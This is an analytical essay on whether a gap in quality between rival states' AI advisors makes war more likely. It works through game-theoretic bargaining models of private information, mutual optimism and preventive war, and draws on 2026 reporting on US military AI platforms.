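# Unequal AI advisors between rivals and the risk of war

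## What an AI advisor is and how a gap between rivals could matter

A government considering war has to judge what its rival wants, how hard the rival would fight, who would win, and which offer might settle the dispute peacefully. Leaders have long asked intelligence analysts, general staffs and diplomats these questions, and they and their staffs now also ask AI systems. An AI advisor is an AI system that gives a leader forecasts, analysis or recommendations but leaves the decision to the leader. This definition excludes weapons that choose their own targets, but it includes even a chatbot that helps a foreign ministry draft its opening offer.

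Rivals are unlikely to have equally good AI advisors, which raises the question of whether war becomes more likely when one side's advisor is much better than the other's. Nobody has yet traced a war to such a difference, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from formal models, statistics on past disputes, experiments and war games. What this evidence implies depends a good deal on what "better" means, since an advisor can be strong in one respect and weak in another.

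### What makes an advisor good

Accuracy is how close an advisor's forecasts come to what happens. Calibration is narrower. It is how well the advisor's stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about seventy of every hundred events given a 70 percent chance should occur. An advisor that gave every border crisis the historical average chance of war would be well calibrated across many crises but nearly useless in any one of them. Bad calibration is perhaps the more dangerous fault, because a leader who is told that an attack has a 90 percent chance of success, when the right figure is 60 percent, may launch an attack that isn't worth the risk. Both properties are hard to check when forecasts take years to resolve.

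An advisor may also search for options, and it might find a compromise or a plan of attack that no diplomat or general had thought of. Speed matters in a crisis because an answer is useless after the deadline, but a fast advisor may not be accurate.

Access to secret data may matter more than the choice of model. Two governments could run the same commercial system and still get unequal advice if only one of them can connect it to satellite images and intercepted messages. Part of the value comes from combining sources. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, describes a hypothetical AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply chains, equipment readiness and deployments. If an officer asked which units would probably face readiness problems within 60 days, the system could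 infer an answer that no single document contained. Lee was worried about a military leaking its own secrets this way, but an advisor could presumably draw the same kind of inference about a rival's units from scattered intelligence.

Resistance to deception is a separate part of advisor quality, because a rival has a strong reason to feed an advisor false material. An advisor may do badly when someone is trying to fool it, even if it does well otherwise. Whether the leader listens determines how much good advice influences the decision, but it is not a property of the advisor. Advisor quality therefore means how accurate and well calibrated the forecasts are, how good the options are, and how hard the advisor is to deceive. Speed and secret data matter only to the extent that they improve these in the time available.

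### Government use in 2026

The United States publishes a good deal about its own adoption of AI. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI there as a race in which "speed wins" and wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. He also judges that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the degree to which an AI system pursues what people intend. The declared aim is "Military AI Dominance". The memorandum covers weapons and office work as well as advice, so an advisor gap in America's favour is one part of that policy goal.

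Of the strategy's seven lead projects, Agent Network comes closest to an AI advisor. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department is building it with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, and promises that commanders will stay in charge of every decision. Agent Network helps commanders choose operations and targets rather than helping presidents choose between war and a settlement, but an operation can quickly bring a president close to that choice. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, citing CNN's reporting, describes American troops preparing to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's false reading of its cargo.

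GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models, has the widest reach. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok on 1 September. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, claimed that 1.5 million of 3.5 million personnel were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). At about the same time the Department of War (2026) counted just over 1.6 million people who had used the platform at all in its first six months, so "every day" was probably imprecise. By late September the platform had around 2 million users a week. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* put the number at "up to" 2 million, and the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, put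 it above that. These counts don't measure the quality of the advisors, and much of the work that officials describe is routine. For example, one Army tool cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, and another tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs.

Much less is documented about China. Hours before Xi Jinping arrived in the United States in September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, rejected calls for a slowdown and said the American technology sector "is ahead. It's going to stay ahead." MeriTalk's account of his remarks contains no evidence about the systems that Chinese commanders or leaders use. A lead in commercial models would not show that American leaders have better AI advisors, since a Chinese advisor would draw on Chinese secret files and serve leaders with their own habits of taking advice. American officials assert a gap, but its size and whether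 Beijing believes in it remain open questions.

### Known, hidden and imagined gaps

The advisor gap is the difference in quality between two rivals' AI advisors. Its effects plausibly depend on who knows about it. When both sides know, the side with the worse advisor can take its rival's confidence as a sign of real knowledge and lower its own demands, but it may also fear what the rival will learn next.

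A hidden gap removes that possibility, because the worse-advised side bargains as if its estimates were as good as its rival's. The gap can be hidden without deliberate concealment, since a government may know that its rival has an AI advisor but underrate it.

An imagined gap is a lead that one side wrongly believes exists. A government that has bought a fluent, overconfident system may believe it is ahead when it is level or behind, and another may fear a foreign lead that does not exist. These beliefs can affect decisions as much as a real gap does. Stanley's claim of an American lead might describe any of these situations, depending on facts that are not public.

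The same definitions cover factions within a state, such as a government and a rebel movement, or two armed parties after central authority collapses, because each side has a leader, something to win, and the option of fighting. Uneven procurement can also create gaps within one army. TechRadar, citing CNN, reports that different American military organisations use different AI systems and check the output in different ways.

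### The bargaining model of war

To see how a gap between rivals' AI advisors could affect the risk of war, it helps to have a theory of why wars happen when both sides could do better without them. The most influential one, set out by the political scientist James Fearon in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that war is costly. Whatever division of the prize a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and avoiding the costs. A good explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped them from reaching that agreement.

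Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A war gives each side an even chance of taking all of it and costs each side 0.1 in the same units. Each side's expected value from fighting is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4, so each should accept any peaceful settlement that gives it more than 0.4. B gets more than 0.4 whenever A gets less than 0.6, so both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. These splits form the bargaining range. In general, if A would win with probability *p* and the costs are *c*A and *c*B, the range runs from *p* − *c*A to *p* + *c*B.

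The width of the range is the sum of the two costs and does not depend on *p*. If a better advisor raises A's chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.7 and both sides know it, the range moves to between 0.6 and 0.8 but does not shrink. B gets a worse deal, but there are still deals that both sides prefer to war.

The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling with its territory, and that the prize can be divided. Fearon accepts that rational states could in principle fight over an indivisible prize, but he thinks this is unlikely to explain much, because states can add side payments or link one issue to another. That leaves him with two other explanations for why rational rivals may fight.

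The first is private information, something one side knows that bears on the outcome of a war and that the other side does not know. Suppose A estimates its own chance of victory at *a* and B estimates its own at *b*. A will then accept no less than *a* − 0.1 and B no less than *b* − 0.1, so a peaceful split of a prize worth 1 exists only if *a* + *b* is no more than 1.2. Correct estimates add up to 1, so the costs of war leave a margin of 0.2 for error. Mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do well and so cannot both be right, uses up that margin. The margin grows with the costs. If a war would cost each side more than half the value of the prize, a peaceful split would exist even if both sides were certain of winning.

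Misjudging the rival's willingness to fight can cause war in a similar way. If A wrongly believes that a war would cost B 0.3, it may demand as much as 0.8. B's real cost is 0.1, so it will fight rather than concede more than 0.6.

Fearon argues that the two sides may not be able to clear up such errors by talking, because each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. A state that seems strong gets better terms, so B cannot easily tell a true claim of strength from a bluff.

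Unequal AI advisors don't fit neatly into this scheme. Fearon lists three reasons why two sides might estimate a war differently: emotional bias, the complexity of the world, and private information. He counts only private information as fully rational, arguing that rational agents with the same information should reach the same conclusion. When analysts differ because some handle complexity better, he calls it bounded rationality. An AI advisor is largely a tool for handling complexity, so a gap between advisors could lead two states to disagree even if they had the same information. But once an advisor has produced an assessment, that assessment is itself private information, and the state holding it has the same incentives to bluff about it as about any other private information.

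Fearon's other route to war is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it has grown stronger. If B expects A's advisors to improve A's odds in a war sharply next year, A can offer generous terms today, but no court can enforce them afterwards. B may then prefer to start a preventive war now, for fear of being weaker later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both routes to the race to build AI far beyond human ability and treats commitment as the more serious problem.

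Two limits of Fearon's model restrict what any evidence can show. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is close to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. So a gap between rivals' AI advisors could at most raise or lower the odds of war. The model also treats each state as a single person who suffers the war's losses. Fearon sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits while others suffer the losses, though he believes such cases matter a great deal in practice. A dictator who wants a war to silence opposition at home may not be deterred by an accurate forecast of defeat.

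### Two opposed expectations

The same model can be used to argue that better advice removes the misjudgements that lead to war, or that unequal advice creates them. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a blog post from a summer project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, includes arguments of both kinds. If a great power gains much better prediction and its small opponent does not, the post predicts less private information and fewer wars caused by it. Between two great powers it predicts little change, because each will respond by creating new uncertainty about its forces. But it also says that small powers may be worse at making themselves unpredictable, which would make them easier to attack, and that rival states may each trust their own national service and hold on to conflicting forecasts.

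Two cases using the numbers above show how both expectations can hold. Suppose first that A and B each put their own chance of victory at 0.65, when the truth is 0.5. Each holds out for at least 0.55, so no split satisfies both. If A then acquires a good advisor and corrects its estimate to 0.5, it will settle for 0.4, and any split that gives A between 0.40 and 0.45 satisfies both. The gap has made peace possible because the better-advised side lowered its demand.

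Suppose instead that both begin at 0.5, and that A's advisor correctly identifies a flaw in B's air defences that raises A's chance to 0.75. A now holds out for 0.65 and B will concede no more than 0.6, so there is no settlement both would accept. A's judgement has improved in this case as well, but the danger comes from B not knowing about the flaw. A has a reason to keep it secret, because B could repair it.

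## Formal models: how a better advisor creates private information

The two cases with A and B showed only whether any settlement could satisfy both sides, given their beliefs. They left out how the two sides would act on those beliefs, such as how much A would demand and whether B would refuse. Game theory models these choices. In the small game below, a good advisor on one side can lead to a war that would not happen if both sides or neither had the advisor.

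### A game with a single demand

A and B again dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would again cost each of them 0.1. A's chance of winning is now either 0.4 or 0.7, and both sides know that the two values are equally likely. The difference might depend on whether B's air defences have a serious flaw. A makes one demand for a share of the prize, and if B refuses, they fight.

B accepts any demand that leaves it with at least what it expects from war. If A's chance of winning is 0.4, B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it will concede up to 0.5. If A's chance is 0.7, B expects only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and will concede up to 0.8.

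If neither side can tell which value is right, both work with the average, 0.55. B will then concede up to 0.65, and A demands exactly that because it expects only 0.45 from a war. B accepts, and there is peace. If both sides know the true value, A demands 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the value, and B accepts. A's average share is still 0.65, so shared knowledge changes how the two sides divide the stakes in a particular crisis but does not add any risk of war.

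Now suppose that only B has an advisor that can work out the true value, and that A knows this. A could demand 0.5, which B accepts in either case, or it could demand 0.8. If A demands 0.8, then half the time A is strong, and B, knowing this, accepts. The other half of the time A is weak, B refuses, and they fight a war worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A. Demanding 0.8 is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 to A on average, which is more than 0.5. So A demands 0.8, and war follows half the time.

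A has made no mistake here. It knows that its demand may provoke a war and accepts the risk for the sake of a better deal. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) analyses the same kind of game and describes this risk-return trade-off as one of the most widely accepted rationalist explanations for war. The war comes from the worse-advised side asking for too much, not from the better-advised side using its knowledge to attack.

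B doesn't gain from its advisor either. On average it still gets 0.35, as it did when nobody knew anything, while A's average falls from 0.65 to 0.55. A bears the whole loss from the wars because it had been getting everything above B's minimum.

### The condition for war

The result can be stated for any numbers. Let q be the probability that A is strong, and let the spread be the difference between B's two possible estimates, here 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If A is strong, the high demand gains it the spread, because it gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. If A is weak, the high demand costs it the difference between the safe 0.5 and the war's 0.3. That difference is always the total cost of war to both sides, 0.2. A therefore gambles when

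q × spread > (1 − q) × total cost of war.

With even odds, the left-hand side is 0.15 and the right-hand side is 0.10, so A gambles. If a war cost each side 0.2 rather than 0.1, the right-hand side would be 0.20, and A would play safe. At the original cost of 0.1, A gambles once q is above 0.4, and war then happens with probability 1 − q. The risk is therefore highest, at almost 60 percent, when A is just confident enough to gamble. When A is 90 percent sure that it is strong, it still makes the high demand but is wrong only one time in ten.

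A weaker advisor on B's side may not lead to war. Suppose B's advisor names the right value only two times in three. B's estimate of A's chance is then 0.6 after one report and 0.5 after the other, so it will concede up to 0.7 or 0.6. If A demands 0.7, it can expect 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. B accepts a demand of 0.6 after either report, so A demands 0.6 and there is no war. B's average share rises to 0.4, so B does better with a mediocre advisor than with a perfect one.

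The effect of the advisor gap is therefore abrupt. With even odds, A gambles only when the spread exceeds 0.2, which requires an advisor that is right more than five times in six. Below that accuracy the gap causes no wars in this game, and above it war follows half the time. Other numbers would move the threshold, and a mixture of many possible strengths would smooth it out, but small and large gaps can have quite different effects.

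A can also reduce the risk without catching up completely. Suppose B's advisor is perfect and A buys one that is right 80 percent of the time. A will make the high demand only when its advisor reports that A is strong. War happens only when that report is wrong, so it happens in one crisis in ten rather than one in two.

These results assume that A knows how good B's advisor is. If A doesn't know about the gap, it believes that B is as ignorant as itself and demands 0.65. B accepts when its advisor finds that A is strong and fights when it finds that A is weak. War again occurs half the time, but now B gains. Even the mediocre advisor then causes war half the time, because B will concede only 0.6 after the advisor's less favourable report about A.

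An imagined information gap does even more damage than a real one. Suppose neither side knows the true value, but A wrongly believes that B does. A gambles by demanding 0.8, and B always refuses because it relies on the average value and will concede no more than 0.65.

| Who knows A's true chance | A's demand | Chance of war | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
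| Both sides | 0.5 or 0.8 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Only B, roughly (right two times in three), and A is aware of it | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Only B, exactly, and A is aware of it | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Only B, exactly, and A is unaware of it | 0.65 | 1/2 | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Neither side, but A believes that B knows exactly | 0.8 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The last two rows are extreme partly because A demands the most it believes B will accept. A more cautious A would leave a margin big enough for small errors about B's advisor, but not for large ones.

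### When the better-informed side makes the demand

The advisor might instead belong to A, the side making the demand. With the numbers used so far, peace is still possible. A can demand 0.65 whatever its advisor reports, so B learns nothing from the demand and accepts it. Even a strong A prefers 0.65 to a war worth 0.6.

A problem arises when A may learn something more extreme. Let its chance of winning be 0.3 or 0.9, again with even odds. The average is 0.6, so if B learns nothing from A's demand, it will concede at most 0.7. But a strong A expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war and will not settle for 0.7. If B were certain that A was strong, it would concede even the whole prize, since fighting would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to it.

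B has no reason to believe A's claim to be strong, because if B always gave in to a demand for the whole prize, a weak A would make that demand too. A weak A that is honest gets 0.4. Suppose B refuses the demand three times in four. A weak A that bluffs then gets the whole prize a quarter of the time and otherwise fights a war worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it expects 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as if it were honest. If B refused any less often, weak states would bluff and the high demand would no longer be believable. B is willing to refuse because a strong A leaves it with nothing either way.

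A strong A can therefore prove its strength only by running a 75 percent risk of war. Since A is strong half the time, three in eight crises end in war. There would be no war if neither side knew A's true chance, or if both did. The example quantifies Fearon's incentive to misrepresent. It also matters which side has the better advisor. With even odds, a perfect advisor on the side receiving the demand leads to war when the spread exceeds the total cost of war. If the side making the demand has the advisor, the spread must exceed twice that cost.

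The calculation assumes that A has no easier way to convince B. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, disputes this, arguing that soldiers and leaders have historically found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without giving up much. A parade or a weapons test may be enough. An advisor's forecast is probably harder to show than a missile, because B cannot easily check it and the evidence behind it may reveal a weakness that B could fix. Whether disclosure could still deter B is a separate question.

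### Can rational rivals fight out of optimism?

So far only one side has had private information. If both have advisors, each may receive an encouraging forecast, and they might fight because both expect to do well. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made this idea of mutual optimism famous, but political scientists have argued for nearly twenty years about whether it can lead rational leaders to war.

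Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism doesn't cause war. They start with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats a random roll more often than it loses. But Bob will reason the same way and play only with a 4 or more, and against such a Bob her 4 can at best tie, so she needs a 5. Bob works this out too, so a 5 is no longer enough, and each would play only with a 6. They never play, because two 6s would tie and both players would still pay the fee.

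Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for states. They assume that both sides share a common prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had no private information, and that either side can choose a negotiated settlement at any moment before the fighting, on terms that do not depend on who chose it. Under these assumptions, war never happens in equilibrium, where each side is doing the best it can given what the other does. For a war to start, each side would have to expect more from fighting than from settling, averaged over all the situations in which they would fight. But their chances of victory add up to 1, their shares in the settlement add up to 1, and war is costly, so the two expectations cannot both be right. As Fey and Ramsay put it, if both countries know they are about to fight and have a hot line, at least one of them will want to make a call.

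A leader whose AI advisor estimates a 70 percent chance of victory should ask why the rival, who presumably has an advisor too, is still willing to fight. That willingness is evidence that 70 percent is too high, and an advisor that leaves it out of the forecast is less accurate than it appears.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay's assumptions rule out war whether or not states are optimistic. Since either side can always choose the settlement, a state can impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. In their example, which has no uncertainty, one state expects 1/4 from war but only 1/5 from the settlement. There is still no war in Fey and Ramsay's model, because the other state prefers the settlement and chooses it. In reality the dissatisfied state would attack. Slantchev and Tarar then add a hot line to the usual bargaining game and find that the satisfied state never has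 to concede anything because it can keep talking forever, a result they call "substantively silly".

The two pairs also disagree about when optimism has to exist. Fey and Ramsay note that in a game like the one with the single demand, A is no longer optimistic once B has refused 0.8, since A learns from the refusal that it is weak. A would now offer a better deal, but the rules do not allow one. Slantchev and Tarar answer that this holds only because the game has two possible strengths. Their example has three, with the opponent's chance of winning at 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 and costs of 0.1 a side. If the middle value has a probability of 1/3 and the highest has a probability below 0.4, the uninformed state begins with the lowest offer. After a refusal, it is still hopeful enough that it would make the middle offer if it had another chance, and the strongest opponent would refuse that too.

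Much of this dispute is about words. Fey and Ramsay accept that a state may risk war for better terms but deny that this should count as war from mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar define optimism by the beliefs that lead each side to take the risk, and find that war in their game happens if and only if both sides are optimistic. Neither pair contests that private information can lead rational states to war, which is what matters for the effect of an advisor gap. It is less certain how long that information stays private once bargaining begins, and a long negotiation with room for new offers should be safer than a single ultimatum.

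### Giving one side full information

Later work by Fey and Ramsay bears more directly on unequal advisors. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, drop the requirement that both sides choose war and find that mutual optimism is then not always necessary or sufficient for war. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, develop this with an example about a new weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Each country is equally likely to be able to attack with the weapon, only defend against it, or be unprepared. An attacker beats an unprepared country 90 percent of the time but a defended one only 30 percent of the time. All other pairings are even. Peace gives each country half of the prize, and either can reject it and start a war at a small cost.

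If each country knows only its own type, those able to attack do so and the others hold back, so war occurs in five of the nine equally likely pairings. Two defended countries stay at peace, although each is optimistic, with an average chance of victory of about 57 percent against an unknown opponent. Each reasons that a rival able to attack would already have done so. A rival that holds back must therefore be defended or unprepared, and the chance of victory against either type is only 50 percent.

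Now suppose one country has full information. It attacks whenever the odds favour it, so if it doesn't attack, its rival learns that the odds don't favour the informed country. A defended rival then has reason to trust its optimism, and it attacks. In the example, war now occurs in seven of the nine pairings instead of five. If both countries have full information, it occurs only in the four pairings where one side has a real advantage. Fey and Ramsay show that in models of this kind, whenever both sides are optimistic, giving one of them full information must lead to war, even if there was peace before.

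This result is the closest the formal literature comes to a direct warning about a large advisor gap. It depends heavily on the assumption that the two countries can only keep the even split or fight. That may describe a frozen border that no government dares to discuss, but it describes a negotiation poorly, since two countries that both know the odds could avoid war by agreeing on an unequal split.

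### Advisors that start from different assumptions

All of these models assume a common prior. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam dropped this assumption in a 2004 model, in which states may begin with different beliefs about a war for reasons other than private information. These differences can lead to war. The dice argument no longer holds in this model, because a leader learns nothing new from a rival's willingness to fight. Each side already knew that the other was hopeful and thinks the other is wrong.

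Fey and Ramsay show that, mathematically, a game with different priors is equivalent to one in which the two sides share a prior but process information imperfectly. Their result still holds if leaders ignore bad news or fail to notice what a missing signal implies, but it breaks down if, for example, a leader rules out a possibility that is true. A leader who trusts an AI advisor would make this error if the advisor gave no weight to the scenario actually unfolding.

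Two national AI systems could plausibly start from different assumptions, since their developers train them on different material and tune them differently. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein similarly argues that AI systems and humanity could disagree about the odds of victory in a conflict because they may analyse information in very different ways. He proposes designing AI systems that analyse information more like people do. Between two states, the analogous remedy would be advisors that reason alike, or at least a common set of past wars on which to compare them. Sharing raw intelligence would not be enough, because the advisors would still weigh it differently.

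Goldstein is also a reminder that the common prior is an assumption about the leaders as well as their advisors. Experiments on overconfidence give some reason to doubt that people actually draw the dice player's inference.

### Uncertainty created on purpose

*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* gives a reason to doubt that better advisors will eventually remove all private information. It draws on a model that Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori published in 2008, in which states begin with no secrets about their strength and create uncertainty on purpose, for example by arming unpredictably.

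Adding one step to the single-demand game shows why. Suppose everyone knows B's air defences have a flaw, so that A's chance of winning a war is 0.7. Before A makes its demand, B can secretly repair the flaw at a cost of 0.1, which lowers A's chance to 0.4. If A were sure that B would make the repair, it would demand only 0.5, and B could skip the repair and save 0.1. If A were sure that B would not make the repair, it would demand 0.8. B would do better to repair the flaw and fight, which is worth 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.4 after the costs of war and repair, than to accept 0.2. So there is no equilibrium in which A is sure whether B has made the repair.

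In the stable outcome, both sides randomize. B makes the repair 60 percent of the time, which leaves A indifferent between its two demands. A demands 0.8 a third of the time, which leaves B indifferent about whether to make the repair. War breaks out when A makes the high demand and B has made the repair, which happens one time in five, even though neither side had private information at the start.

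If A had an advisor that always detected the repair, A would demand 0.5 after a repair and 0.8 otherwise, B would always make the repair, and the risk of war would disappear. But B would then have a reason to look for some other preparation that the advisor could not see. The post makes this argument by analogy with satellites, which made the physical world more transparent while states turned to new forms of secrecy and espionage such as hacking. It also suggests that a rival could offset an advisor's ability to spot weaknesses in real time by randomising its behaviour. The outcome depends on whether B can hide things faster than A's advisor can learn to find them, which the model does not address.

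### What the models cannot settle

The numbers in these games are invented, and the conclusions are sensitive to them. The games show that the most important quantities are the spread between the forecasts a better advisor might produce and the total cost of war, but they do not measure either one. If no advisor can forecast the outcome of a war well enough to create a large spread, the main mechanism does not operate. Nuclear war between great powers might cost so much more than the prize is worth that no realistic spread would be large enough.

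The rules of bargaining matter just as much. Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge that the gamble is the only equilibrium in their kind of game when one side has all the bargaining power. When both sides can make offers, there are also equilibria in which neither takes the risk. Real crises have several rounds, mediators and allies, and we cannot use a model to determine in advance which simplified version fits a particular crisis.

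Even with the right numbers and rules, the models could give only the odds of war in a crisis, as Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term*.

The games also begin with a dispute already under way, but an advisor might affect how many disputes arise. Suppose that A already holds half of the prize and believes that its chance of winning a war is 0.55. War is then worth 0.45 to A, so it is content. If its advisor reports that the chance is 0.7, war is worth 0.6, and A has a reason to start a crisis. A report of 0.4 would leave it content. Better advice can only add crises in this example, but in other cases it could prevent a crisis that a state was about to start because of a wrong estimate.

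The same war can fit more than one model. Fey and Ramsay ask whether Germany's leaders in 1914 were optimistic about fighting France and Russia. They quote Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, who expected to face Russia before long and thought Germany should start a preventive war while it could still come out fairly well. If he meant it, the cause was fear of Russia's future strength, and perfect information about the armies of 1914 would not have removed that fear.

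## Formal models: a temporary lead and preventive war

For a leader in Moltke's position, better advice may even strengthen the motive for war by showing how soon decline will come. A lead in AI advisors could also be the advantage about to disappear.

### War between states that know everything

The political scientist Robert Powell built a general account of wars caused by shifts in power. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he objects that the usual models of private information assume a state that knew everything would always rather buy off a dissatisfied rival than fight, however much the rival wanted.

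Britain in the 1930s did not behave that way. It was unsure of Hitler's aims at first and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that they understood him, and this made them more willing to fight. Long civil wars raise a similar difficulty. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Powell, following Fearon, doubts that the two sides were still misjudging each other's strength after years of combat.

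An example with two prizes shows what else might cause war. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, such as two years of revenue from an oil field. Whoever wins a war this year takes both. A's chance of winning is 0.7 now and will fall to 0.3 next year, and both sides know it. A war costs each side 0.1 in either year.

A war this year is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to A. To prevent it, B can offer A at most the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Next year, a war will be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to A, and if B makes the demand that year, it will leave A with exactly that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to A, so A attacks.

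The war leaves B with 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both sides would do better if B gave A all of this year's prize and 0.4 of next year's, which would leave B with 0.6. But A knows that next year B will have no reason to hand over more than 0.2.

In general, if A's chance of winning falls from p1 to p2, A fights when 2 × p1 − p2 exceeds 1. The cost of war doesn't affect this condition because it lowers the value of fighting now and the value of A's threat next year by the same amount. A fights if its chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3, which gives 1.1, but accepts peace if it falls only to 0.5, which gives 0.9.

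Whether war occurs can depend on who makes next year's demand. If A could make it, B would concede up to 0.4. The threshold for war would then be 1.2 instead of 1, and the fall from 0.7 to 0.3 would no longer lead to war. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3, which gives 1.3, still would.

Since p2 cannot be less than zero, A fights only if p1 is above 0.5. The side tempted to attack is therefore one that is strong now, while a rival that is catching up would rather wait. This threshold is lower when the future is longer. With ten yearly prizes and a fall in A's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.2 after the first year, a war now is worth 3.9 to A, while peace is worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.7. A would then attack even though it would probably lose, but it still has to be stronger now than it will be later.

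Some wars do not fit even that weaker condition. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War, whereas in Fearon's and Powell's models such states keep the peace while they grow. A state that is behind in AI but catching up may likewise go to war before it has caught up.

Powell's own version has an endless series of prizes, and a war destroys a share of their value. When states care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition for war is

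fall in the chance of winning × share of value that survives > share destroyed.

If war destroys a fifth of the value, the fall must exceed 0.25 to cause war. If it destroys a third, the fall must exceed 0.5, and if it destroys half or more, no fall is big enough. The condition applies to each step of the decline, so speed matters as well as size. When war destroys a fifth of the value, a fall of 0.3 in one year leads to war, but three yearly falls of 0.1 do not.

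Powell finds the same mechanism in pre-emptive attacks. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If war would destroy a fifth of the value of what is in dispute, it follows when striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points and being struck first lowers it by as much. An AI advisor that an enemy could disable in the opening hours of a war might create this kind of first-strike advantage.

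Leaders can also face a commitment problem at home. Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.7, that the war would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 1, and that whichever faction rules A keeps nine-tenths of what the country holds, leaving the rest to the opposition. The ruling faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in power in peacetime and a 90 percent chance after a victory. B would concede up to 0.76 to avoid war. The ruling faction can expect 0.38 from that deal and about 0.46 from fighting, so it chooses war, even though A as a whole would do better with the deal. The deal fails because the opposition cannot credibly promise the faction a good share after taking over. A faction that would lose the state's AI advisors along with office would have one more reason to fear losing power.

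### Shifts that a rival cannot see

In these examples everyone can see the decline coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make, rather than from economic growth. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, there is peace, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. If the rival cannot detect the investment, the state may be tempted to build up in secret and present its new strength as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a buildup.

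Very little evidence may be enough for A to attack. Let A's chance of winning be 0.8 in the two-prize example, and suppose that it will drop to 0.2 next year if B has a secret programme and otherwise stay the same. A war now is worth 1.5 to A. Peace is worth at most 1.7 if B has no programme and at most 1.1 if it has one. A therefore attacks once it puts the chance of a programme above one-third. Just above that threshold, almost two in three of its attacks will be on a rival with no programme.

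Such suspicions about AI are hard to settle because satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show which models run in it or how good those models are.

A better advisor on the fearful side can reduce the risk of war here. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B has a programme, which is enough for A to attack without further information. If A's advisor is right 60 percent of the time, a report that B has no programme lowers that chance only to 40 percent, and A still attacks. If the advisor is right 80 percent of the time, the same report lowers the chance to 20 percent and A keeps the peace, so A attacks half as often.

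Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser's *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (2017) gives a similar result with a fuller model. In the model, a state that wants a nuclear bomb faces a rival with an imperfect intelligence system. The state can refuse inspection, and only it knows how much inspection would harm it. The rival is aggressive when its intelligence is less accurate and less inclined to attack when its intelligence is highly accurate. There is still some chance of what Jelnov and colleagues call a tragic outcome, in which the state does not build the bomb and the intelligence system correctly indicates this, but the state refuses inspection anyway and the rival attacks.

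On this evidence, an advisor gap is more dangerous when A, the side that fears decline, has the worse advisor. An accurate advisor would still tell A about real programmes, and A would attack some of them, but a state that expected to be caught would have less reason to start a programme.

### Does a lead in advisors open a window for war?

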